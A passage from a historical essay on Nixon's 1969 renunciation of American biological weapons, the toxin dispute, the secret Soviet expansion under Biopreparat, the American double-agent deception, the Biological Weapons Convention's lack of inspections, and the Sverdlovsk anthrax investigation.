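The $7 million a year paid for a very small arsenal. Wheeler himself said that the stockpiles came to pounds rather than tons, and Vannoy had admitted that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological weapons. The staff concluded that a full capability would require a larger program, with political consequences they called unacceptable. The Chiefs' argument for deterrence therefore depended on a larger arsenal than the one the $7 million paid for.

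The American program also risked showing poorer states that a cheap weapon worked. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. But the argument depends on other governments following the American example, and the minutes contain no evidence that they would.

Nobody refuted the Chiefs' point that the United States could not verify rival programs. The council staff described the biological threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable". But verification matters most when a state's choice depends on what its rival is doing, and the officials who favored renunciation did not think the American choice depended on rival programs. William Cargo of the State Department said in October that the problem became less acute if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that once the United States had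 limited itself unilaterally, it could support a treaty for whatever benefits the treaty might bring.

Wheeler relented later in the November meeting. He said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research program aimed at defense. Secretary of State William Rogers then observed that there was not much disagreement.

### Protecting the chemical arsenal

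The chemical stockpile was far larger, at about 30,000 tons of agent, and its supporters were losing influence. Laird told the council that the United States was on the verge of losing its chemical capability. He considered chemical warfare necessary for deterrence, and thought the administration was falling into a trap by treating it together with biological warfare, because people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too. Since the summer he had been telling his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare. On the eve of the meeting he told Kissinger that biological research was defensible but that nobody could support biological warfare.

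Giving up the biological program would therefore make the chemical one easier to defend. Nixon agreed that the two had to be separated. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, recorded his decision and began by abolishing the term CBW. It confirmed that the United States would keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It also extended the no-first-use pledge to incapacitating chemicals, but exempted tear gas and herbicides.

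The officials at the November meeting hardly raised moral objections to biological weapons, but they talked a good deal about publicity. Laird complained that the review had no plan for handling the public and Congress. Nixon wanted a positive statement that would present the decision as an example of the right leadership and show that he had national security in mind. He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department, where the government could still get the information it needed, and said this "relaxes the scientists".

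Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons. There is no sign that he consulted the Soviet Union first, though Kissinger told the British ambassador the day before. Nixon also endorsed the principles of a separate treaty on biological weapons that Britain had proposed. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this and other arms control successes. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, and Nixon was privately dismissive of the Biological Weapons Convention that followed.

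Nixon had also promised to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. His administration insisted that the Protocol did not prohibit tear gas or herbicides, but many governments disagreed. According to the US State Department, the Senate ratified neither the Protocol nor the Biological Weapons Convention during Nixon's first term. The renunciation did not need a Senate vote, which is one reason it happened so quickly.

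### Research on offense for the sake of defense

Nixon's public statement limited biological research to defensive measures such as immunization and safety. The secret NSDM 35 set the same limit but added that it "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents necessary to determine what defenses the country required.

That clause settled an argument from the October meeting. Vannoy had claimed that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defenses. When Kissinger asked whether this made purely defensive research pointless, Vannoy agreed that it did. Others tried to separate defensive research from offensive research. The CIA's representative suggested that defensive research would exclude preparation for mass production, and the science office's representative suggested excluding engineering development. Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary of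 defense, thought the line hard to draw. They all faced the same difficulty, which was that a laboratory studying how an enemy might attack does some of the work that the enemy would do.

The clause also posed a problem for Nixon's endorsement of the British draft treaty. Kissinger had asked in October whether the draft would allow a country to do offensive research for defensive purposes, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department had said no. At the council meeting, Rogers called the draft's language flexible. NSDM 35 avoided the problem by associating the United States with the draft's "principles and objectives" and leaving its specific provisions for later.

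Some of the research remained secret, which made it harder for outsiders to trust the line between offense and defense. In July 1970 Michael Guhin of the council staff questioned whether the program still needed classified work. He noted that Congress kept asking for clarification and that even Kissinger's statements showed confusion. The first annual review of the program identified only one area that might need secrecy, the characteristics of warning systems, since an enemy who knew them might evade them. It recommended a committee to define the research more precisely and decide which parts to classify.

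### The toxin dispute

The November announcement did not settle what would happen to toxins. In December the New York Times reported that agencies disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. This mattered because the United States had renounced biological weapons entirely but was keeping chemical ones for retaliation. It had a fairly small toxin stockpile, consisting of 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one and small research quantities of others.

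DuBridge and Guhin both wanted to class toxins as chemicals, DuBridge because toxins, unlike germs, cannot reproduce. Guhin recommended that the government then judge them by their military usefulness. That standard left little to keep, since the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. Kissinger ordered a separate study on 31 December.

By February 1970 officials were arguing about how the United States might make toxins. Those in Laird's department favored research into chemical synthesis, which the United States could not yet do. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins either by synthesis or from bacteria. Until synthesis worked, that meant growing bacteria in a weapons plant, just after Nixon had told the world that the United States was giving up germ warfare. An inspector or a spy would have had trouble telling such a plant from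 the one he had promised to give up. Meselson had circulated a paper on the question in January.

Nixon also renounced toxins, a decision the National Security Council recorded on 20 February 1970 as National Security Decision Memorandum 44. It covered toxins made by biological processes or by chemical synthesis, and allowed only defensive research. Toxins are scientifically classed as chemicals, which was an argument for keeping them, but renouncing them made Nixon's November 1969 promise to give up biological weapons much easier for outsiders to believe.

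### Destroying the stocks

DuBridge had advised the government in December 1969 to publicize the destruction of its stocks so that the world would keep believing in the new policy. The stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird sent Nixon a plan in July 1970. He intended to cut the biological research budget from about $20 million to $10 million a year and to give the health department the production plant at Pine Bluff and the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Nixon later turned Fort Detrick into a center for cancer research.

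The army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, with wide press coverage. The administration also published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and he accepted. This was an early form of demonstrative verification, although many Soviet officers were not convinced. Giving up the production plant at Pine Bluff was a stronger signal than destroying a small stockpile because, by Wheeler's estimate, the United States would need two to three years to resume production.

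Congress made it harder to restart the biological weapons program. Legislators had been angry mainly about nerve gas. But a law of October 1970 restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of all biological warfare agents as well as lethal chemical agents, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The Senate also voted to forbid spending on moving chemical munitions from Okinawa to the United States.

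In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept a small collection of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. As Wampler notes, the agency had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970 on such agents for use in assassinations. The discovery shows that a president can honestly announce the end of a program without being able to account for everything in it, even in a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature. The collection was not an arsenal for war, and its discovery does not show that the renunciation was insincere.

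### Redundant, or effective and given up anyway?

The simplest explanation is that the United States gave up biological weapons because it already had nuclear ones. The other is that biological weapons worked very well and Nixon gave them up anyway, partly to discourage other countries from wanting them.

Jonathan Tucker stated the second explanation forcefully in his review for Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon had said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. Tucker called these reasons "demonstrably false" because the army's field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and because none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person. He therefore read the renunciation as a misleading message to poorer states that biological weapons were not worth the effort.

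He is probably right about the trials. Bidgood and Revill also report that the trials had greatly increased confidence in the weapons, though the army was partly judging its own success. The claim that the message was deliberately misleading is weaker. The council staff described biological weapons as relatively unreliable and uncontrollable in their top-secret summary, and DuBridge said at the November meeting that he was unsure about epidemics. These officials were talking to each other, with no foreign audience to deceive. They may have been poorly informed about the army's results, or they may have doubted that tests on animals could predict what would happen in a war. Either way, Nixon's public reasons resembled what his advisers were telling him in private.

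The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to. A weapon can be very good at killing civilians and still add little for a country that can destroy the same cities with nuclear missiles in half an hour. The trials showed that biological weapons could work, whereas the council was deciding whether the United States needed them. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against a civilian population, and others at the October meeting could oppose him without disputing that. Their effectiveness strengthened the case for renunciation, because a cheap weapon is more dangerous in the hands of poorer states if it works.

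Redundancy made renunciation acceptable but does not explain its timing, because the United States had kept its biological program alongside a large nuclear arsenal since the 1950s. By 1969, the dead sheep, the leak on Okinawa and the protests over Vietnam had created pressure to act, and the defense secretary wanted to save the chemical arsenal. Without these pressures, a redundant program costing a few million dollars a year could easily have survived for another decade. Kissinger remarked in October that low official interest in biological weapons was a kind of tacit arms control, since attention from senior officials might have given them a higher priority.

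### Why suspected Soviet cheating did not bring the weapons back

The United States did not resume its biological weapons program even when it came to suspect that the Soviet Union was cheating, partly because Nixon's advisers had not assumed in 1969 that the Soviet Union would stop. They also knew they might be unable to tell if it continued. They recommended renunciation because they thought an American biological arsenal would be a poor answer to a Soviet one. Evidence of Soviet cheating confirmed a danger they had already accepted, but it did not change their reasons, since retaliation with biological weapons would still be slow and nuclear weapons were as destructive as before.

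The evidence of cheating did strengthen the case for better intelligence and defenses. NSDM 35 had already ordered the CIA to keep watching other countries' programs and allowed defensive research to continue. The first annual review had called intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs inadequate and recommended giving it more attention.

Other obstacles stood in the way of a return. From 1975 the Biological Weapons Convention made an offensive program illegal, although it had no inspections to catch violators. The plant was gone, and any president who wanted a new one would have had to ask Congress for the money. These obstacles make it impossible to tell how much of the restraint came from the original military judgment and how much from the difficulty of reversing it. Vannoy worried about a nuclear agreement strict enough to remove nuclear weapons as a substitute, but no such agreement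 came about, so the decision was not tested under the hardest conditions.

Ed Regis, whose history of the American program Tucker was reviewing, still considered Nixon's renunciation naive and one of the great failures of recent political history, because the Soviet Union and others carried on. Tucker thought this too harsh and believed many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Neither man could prove what other governments would have done. But to call the decision a failure for American security, Regis would need to show that an American arsenal would have stopped the Soviet program or reduced the harm it could do. The Joint Chiefs could have argued this in 1969, but they dropped the case within a single meeting.

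## The Soviet Union expands its program, 1969 to 1973

At the end of 1971 (Leitenberg's date), while the American army was destroying its biological stocks, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program. Earlier that year, the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and it signed the treaty in April 1972. Whether an American arsenal could have prevented the expansion depends on why Moscow wanted the weapons.

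### The evidence

Historians can read the minutes of Nixon's meeting, but the equivalent Soviet papers are still secret. According to Zilinskas, the officers and officials who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and managers in the program's civilian branch. Some of them defected, and others stayed in Russia and later published memoirs or gave interviews.

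The fullest history is a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen of these scientists and drew on dozens of other sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes the book. After a decade of work, they still could not say for certain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

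The scientists knew their own laboratories well, but none had the clearance to learn what the Politburo (the party's ruling committee) or the General Staff (which planned for the armed forces) had discussed. They learned what they could from military colleagues. Even senior planners may have known little. Between 1990 and 1993, the researcher John Hines and two colleagues drew on interviews with such planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy. The word "biological" appears in neither volume. Some planners may have been hiding the program, but others had probably never heard of it, because it was more secret than the nuclear program.

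The date of the decision to expand the program is uncertain. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971 and mentions a top-secret edict of 1971, but he also dates the new program to 1972. The director of one of the institutes involved has said the work followed from a 1973 decree. These dates are compatible if the leaders approved the program in late 1971, the military reorganized in 1972, and the 1973 decree assigned work to civilian institutes. This sequence is a reconstruction that a new document could disprove.

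### Ovchinnikov asks for money

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo.

Ovchinnikov's field was still suffering from Lysenko's influence. Some of Lysenko's followers ran laboratories, and most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared that the gap with the West would become too wide to close, and decided that only a military program would bring in money quickly enough. In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Most of the former weapons scientists interviewed for the 2012 history agreed that he had done more than anyone to win over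 the leadership.

In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defense required modern biotechnology for biological weapons. This would need a long commitment and a great deal of money, as the nuclear program had. He is said to have modeled the memorandum on one about nuclear weapons that a physicist sent Stalin in 1938. All this comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the program, who never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy.

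Zilinskas believes that Ovchinnikov also used a version of the race argument, telling officials that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make weapons. In 1970 this could only have been a prediction, because the main techniques did not exist yet. Ovchinnikov's colleague Aleksandr Baev dated the start of genetic engineering to American work of 1972 and 1973. But Soviet biologists could see before then that something important was coming and that Americans were funding it. A paper on isolating bacterial genes, which *Nature* published three days before Nixon's announcement, first caught Baev's attention, followed by the news that Congress had voted $10 million for genetics.

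This kind of prediction is very hard to disprove. The United States could show that it had closed a weapons plant, but not that it would never use a technique nobody had invented yet.

Several scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted the program for the political power and research money it would bring him. If so, he had reason to make the race argument even if he didn't believe it.

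### Smirnov defends his program

General Yefim Smirnov was a military doctor who had organized the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and later served as Stalin's health minister. Since 1954 he had headed the General Staff directorate in charge of biological weapons. The scientist Igor Domaradskij called him its "ideologue par excellence".

According to Domaradskij, Smirnov's opponents in the Ministry of Defense complained that the program was not "solving problems" and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Laird's staff and Nixon's science advisers were making much the same argument in Washington. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may have strengthened the position of Smirnov's opponents.

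The new biology gave Smirnov an answer to the complaint that his program did not work. He could also argue that the program was needed because the Americans were lying. Zilinskas thinks he probably told the General Staff that the United States had moved its program out of the army and into private companies and universities. No document records this, but it fits what the security services were telling Soviet scientists.

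Smirnov could also have pointed to American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would harm some populations more than others. The article was one doctor's speculation. But a Soviet military journal was very unlikely to print such a piece without official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed that American journals worked the same way.

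Zilinskas also mentions a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals claimed that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". They cited American defense budget documents from 1963 and 1970. The article came out about six years too late to influence the decision, so it shows at most what Soviet officers might have been reading before it was made.

### The decision

Nixon heard the Joint Chiefs and their critics argue in the same room, but there is no sign that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, ever heard a similar debate. General Andrian Danilevich, a former senior planner on the General Staff, told Hines that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the defense minister determine what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy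 institute, added that the military also defined the threats those forces were meant to meet.

So the same organization judged the danger and chose the response. It had plenty of money and little reason to weigh the cost, most of which fell on other people.

Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo left the military use of genetic engineering to the General Staff, although it must have approved the result. Ovchinnikov's influence on Brezhnev still mattered, because once officials knew that Brezhnev favored something, they told one another that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions. The ministries that built Soviet weapons had no experience of modern biotechnology. Secrecy kept out possible critics, since most people who normally took part in such decisions did not know that this one was under discussion.

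Brezhnev may have had a political motive as well. He was trying to improve relations with the United States over the objections of some colleagues. He reportedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that "we communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while", and promised that massive military programs would continue. Zilinskas thinks the new biological program would have fit that promise. But Brezhnev does not mention biological weapons in the quoted remarks, and a program this secret could reassure only the few people who knew about it.

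### American technology and the Chinese border

The planners in Hines's study repeatedly said that the Soviet military followed the American lead in new weapons. Danilevich gave the example of chemical weapons, which he said nuclear weapons had made a secondary means of war. He said the Soviet Union still could not concede superiority in them to the United States and matched everything the Americans had. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Danilevich's account suggests that Soviet officers could still want to match an American arsenal even when they accepted that nuclear weapons had made it less important.

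The Soviet biological program also imitated the American one. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had an American forerunner from before 1969. The Pentagon had made copying easier by publishing technical details of its own weapons.

China gave the General Staff a separate reason to want biological weapons. In 1966, an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the 4,300-kilometer border to support their country's territorial claims, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought there. According to Danilevich, the General Staff ran three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. The Soviet Union had far better nuclear and conventional forces than China, but nuclear weapons were poorly suited to stopping incursions at many places at once, and using them carried serious political risks. Nuclear weapons were therefore a weaker substitute for biological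 weapons against China than against the United States.

Many of the scientists interviewed for the 2012 history named China as the intended target. They had no access to war plans, so this was an informed guess. If they were right, the General Staff would have wanted the weapons whether or not China or the United States was building them, so the race argument doesn't account for all of the Soviet motive.

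Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff also hoped to use biological weapons to hold back American recovery after a nuclear war. That hope may have helped win support for the program in 1971, but Leitenberg found that the weapons the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He infers that the targets would have been Europe, NATO forces and China.

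### Biopreparat

The 1971 edict gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that would hide much of the work. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. But Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate, which the General Staff set up to replace Smirnov's old directorate. Smirnov ran the new one until he retired in 1985.

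Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the program. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health ran the other three. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a large test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were meant to start mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely. General Wheeler had wanted to keep a similar option at Pine Bluff, on a far smaller scale.

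The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and the work on weapons against animals and crops was code-named Ekology. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part, including Ovchinnikov's own. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development across the government, probably had little say in the original decision, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas think it later became crucial to keeping the program going.

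Ovchinnikov also got the revival of Soviet biology he had wanted. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. His successor at the institute still praises him for persuading the country's leaders to take "biosecurity" seriously, and describes the work as preparation against threats.

Once the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it could not admit that its program existed. The weapons could still be used in a surprise attack or in retaliation, but like Churchill's secret anthrax bombs, they could not deter an attack. This makes the official justification odd, since the usual reason to match a rival's biological weapons is to deter their use.

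### Soviet disbelief

The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, took up the Nixon administration's invitation in August 1972 and toured former weapons laboratories with three other officials. Petrovsky complained at a press conference about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for the journal Science, noted that the conversion had hardly begun and that the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. He wrote that they showed no sign of being impressed by the significance of the change, and he wondered whether they suspected that offensive research was continuing.

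The tour came too late to influence the original decision, although Moscow could still have cancelled a program that had barely started. It was also weak evidence that the work had stopped everywhere, because it could show only that the army was leaving one set of buildings, and a host that wanted to deceive its guests would have arranged much the same tour.

All the former Soviet weapons scientists interviewed for the 2012 history said they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed the claim.

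The briefings show what the KGB wanted scientists to think, but its leaders may not have believed it themselves. Zilinskas has no doubt that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence agency, saw enough raw intelligence to know that the American program had ended. They may not have told anyone else. The GRU often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American strength, which the General Staff then used to get money from the Politburo.

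If an agency would report an American program whether or not one existed, its report is not evidence and should not raise anyone's estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival builds, above the threshold for building. But the Politburo may not have known how uninformative such reports were, and it had no independent source to check them against.

### The double agent

Zilinskas inferred that the intelligence chiefs knew the truth, but American deception makes that less certain. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, they kept it going after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological program. Other American agencies did not know. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in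 early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

For more than a year, American officials secretly told Moscow that Nixon did not mean what he had said, while his advisers were looking for ways to convince the world that he did.

Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, thinks that the deception spurred the Soviet program. He identifies the double agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans. The timing supports him, since the false reports arrived while the Soviet leadership was considering the expansion. The channel does too, because the General Staff got its picture of American forces from the GRU, and a secret that seems to come from a spy can be more convincing than anything a government shows to journalists. But Garthoff has no Soviet document linking the reports to the decision. He also points to an intensification of the Soviet work in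 January 1973, but that came about a year and a half after the messages had stopped.

Accounts of this affair sometimes confuse it with another deception, which concerned nerve gas. The author David Wise told C-SPAN that an army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for 21 years and passed documents to the Russians under FBI control. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of a conference at which Garthoff reportedly said that an FBI and army operation may have encouraged the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. The newsletter took him to mean the Cassidy case. Its report is secondhand and mostly about chemical weapons, so it adds little to Garthoff's argument about the biological program.

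Leitenberg reached the opposite conclusion from Garthoff after interviewing former members of the Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the program. He calls the deception "incomprehensibly foolish" but thinks it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. The Central Committee documents he has from 1986 to 1992 never mention the false reports, and Soviet intelligence apparently never located the secret American program it had heard about.

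This evidence is more direct than Garthoff's, but it also has gaps. The documents begin about 15 years after the decision, when officials had little reason to discuss an old intelligence report, and the scientists were not cleared to know what had persuaded the General Staff. The most telling point may be that the Soviet program continued despite 20 years of fruitless searching for an American one. If the program had depended on the belief that the Americans were cheating, that failure should have weakened the case for it.

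Leitenberg's conclusion is also limited to the decision to violate the treaty. In their 2012 book, he and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and allow that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, the Federation of American Scientists reports. They also contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012).

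These claims are compatible. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the fear of China could have produced a large program on their own, and the double agent's reports may still have made parts of it bigger. Garthoff's claim is less well supported if he means that the program would not have expanded without those reports.

### Could the United States have prevented it?

If Nixon had kept the American program, Smirnov could have pointed to a real rival, and his opponents could not have cited the American renunciation. If Garthoff is right about the 1967 decree, Moscow had already ordered preparations in response to the American program. The General Staff matched American chemical weapons even though it considered them secondary. The fear of China would have been the same. This suggests that the Soviet program would have grown anyway, perhaps with less internal argument.

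The American renunciation may still have encouraged the Soviet program. It raised *v*, the advantage of building alone, because the Soviet Union could now hope to be the only superpower with biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against was central to the decision. But that advantage came from secrecy and new biology, and keeping the old American arsenal would not have removed it. To compete, the United States would have had to start its own genetic engineering program, which would have proved Ovchinnikov's prediction right.

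Better proof of the American renunciation might have done more to restrain the Soviet program than an American arsenal, but it would have swayed only some of the people involved. The intelligence chiefs did not need proof if they already knew the truth. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had reason to resist it, since their careers and budgets depended on an American threat. The officers who doubted the value of biological weapons would have been the most likely to use it, to answer Smirnov's claim that the Americans were cheating.

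They would have needed it by 1970 or early 1971, when the United States had little to offer. The army did not start destroying its stocks until 1971, and it was still keeping some of its defensive research secret. Even complete access to Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff would not have disproved a story about hidden work in universities and private companies.

Russia has also continued to make the accusation since the Soviet Union collapsed. CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) is a chronology of false Russian claims that the United States maintained an offensive program in laboratories around the world, particularly in former Soviet republics such as Georgia. These claims suggest that a government can keep repeating such a charge for as long as it is useful. They do not prove that the generals of 1971 could not have been persuaded, because officials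 in Putin's government have their own reasons for making them.

Still, the United States would have done better to stop the double agent's messages in November 1969, when Nixon made his announcement, instead of a year and a half later. It would have lost almost nothing by doing so.

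## How the Soviet program stayed hidden, and the search for inspections, 1972 to 2026

The Soviet Union kept its enlarged program secret for most of the two decades after it signed the BWC in April 1972. The treaty gave other governments no right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Their information came from satellites, rumors, one deadly accident and, eventually, defectors.

### The treaty and its missing inspections

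The first article of the BWC bans its parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for using them in war. The second article requires parties to destroy what they already have or convert it to peaceful use. The ban therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty does not list research among the forbidden activities.

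Under the treaty text reproduced by Kenya's Interior Ministry (2024), a party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia is the only country that has ever lodged such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and only China voted with it for an inquiry.

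Historians disagree about whether Britain's original draft of the treaty included inspections. Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted the draft's provisions for on-site verification. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in their history of Nixon's decision, write that the draft had no such provisions.

The draft of 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints, contains a complaints procedure but no routine inspections. If a party believed that someone had used biological weapons against it, the UN Secretary-General would investigate without delay. If it believed only that another party was making them, it could complain to the Security Council, which could then ask the Secretary-General to investigate. Parties promised to cooperate fully with any investigation. The British minister George Thomson explained the lack of inspections to Parliament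 that November, in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* (1969). He said that inspectors would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse them, and that they still could not guarantee that nobody was making the weapons in secret.

So Tucker and Mahan are right about inspections, although an investigation under the British draft might have brought experts to a suspect site. Leitenberg is right that the British draft banned research aimed at production and that the final treaty dropped this ban. The final text developed from a Soviet redraft of March 1971. It also lacked the British draft's express ban on use and the Secretary-General's role in investigating use, as another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1971).

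The lost procedure would have done little to expose the Soviet program. It made investigation automatic only for an attack on another party. An inquiry into secret production needed a request from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up the weapons, which made it easier to accept a treaty without inspections because signing required almost no further concessions. Nixon's advisers had not made that earlier decision depend on Soviet conduct, so they had less need to verify what the Soviets did. The United States also had no arsenal left to trade for Soviet inspections.

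But the renunciation cannot be the main reason that the treaty lacks inspections. Britain left them out more than four months before Nixon's announcement, and Thomson defended the omission eight days before the announcement. The Soviet Union had also resisted foreign inspectors on its territory since the 1940s. If the United States had insisted on inspections, there would most likely have been no treaty.

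### Sverdlovsk

In September 1975, six months after the treaty came into force, the Boston Globe reported that American officials feared a Soviet violation, partly because satellites had photographed suspicious plants. But the photographs could not show whether a plant made weapons or belonged to the civilian industry that served as cover for the weapons program.

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The first reports emerged that October. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighborhood where people had died (Hoffman 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Soviet officials insisted that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

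The story was plausible because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it from meat. Autopsies could test it, since anthrax that people eat attacks the gut and anthrax that they inhale attacks the chest. Soviet pathologists carried out autopsies within weeks of the outbreak. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but two of the pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples in Sverdlovsk, where foreign scientists could not see them. In 1993, 14 years after the outbreak, the two pathologists and American colleagues published findings from 42 of the victims, which pointed to inhaled anthrax.

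The United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980. In a 1984 report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, it formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological program and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins. The toxin charge referred largely to "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon in Southeast Asia. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, and his colleagues argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

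The weak accusation reduced the credibility of the strong one, about Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to present the tainted-meat account, and Meselson was among the scientists who found it plausible. That September, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for the American accusations "largely discredited" and criticized the government for mechanically repeating its version of Sverdlovsk every year. The federation was wrong about Sverdlovsk, but it had reason to be skeptical. The government had asked the public to trust secret intelligence on both accusations, and independent scientists had been able to examine the evidence for one of them and found it poor.

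### The field study

The dispute ended when outsiders could go to the city. Meselson took a team there in 1992 and 1993, and *Science* published their results in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*. Without the hospital records, the researchers reconstructed the epidemic from an official list of the dead, graves, the pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and bereaved families. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and mapped where the patients had been in the daytime in early April.

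Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

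Many of the interviews relied on memories from 13 years earlier, but forgetfulness would have scattered the cases around the map rather than lining them up with the wind. Bad meat could not easily explain the pattern either, since people would have fallen ill wherever it was sold. The study was also unusually credible because Meselson had earlier leaned toward the Soviet account.

The map could not show why the army had the anthrax. Defensive research can also require live bacteria, and an accident in a vaccine laboratory might have left a similar trail. Sverdlovsk therefore showed that Soviet officials had lied about an accident, but the West needed someone who had worked in the offensive program to prove that it existed.

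### Pasechnik and Alibek

On 6 October 1989 American and Soviet scientists met at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons, and the next day the Americans visited a military medical institute in Leningrad (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). The Shemyakin, Yuri Ovchinnikov's old institute, had taken part in the secret program. In late October Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Americans had been close to people who knew about the program, but scientific courtesy visits gave them no way to learn what those people knew.

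Pasechnik described a huge research organization behind Biopreparat's civilian cover, whose work included genetically engineered germs. He was a single source with limited knowledge of the military side, but he had run one of the main institutes, and British and American officials could compare his account with the satellite pictures and older reports that had puzzled them. His information made their suspicions specific enough to raise with Moscow.

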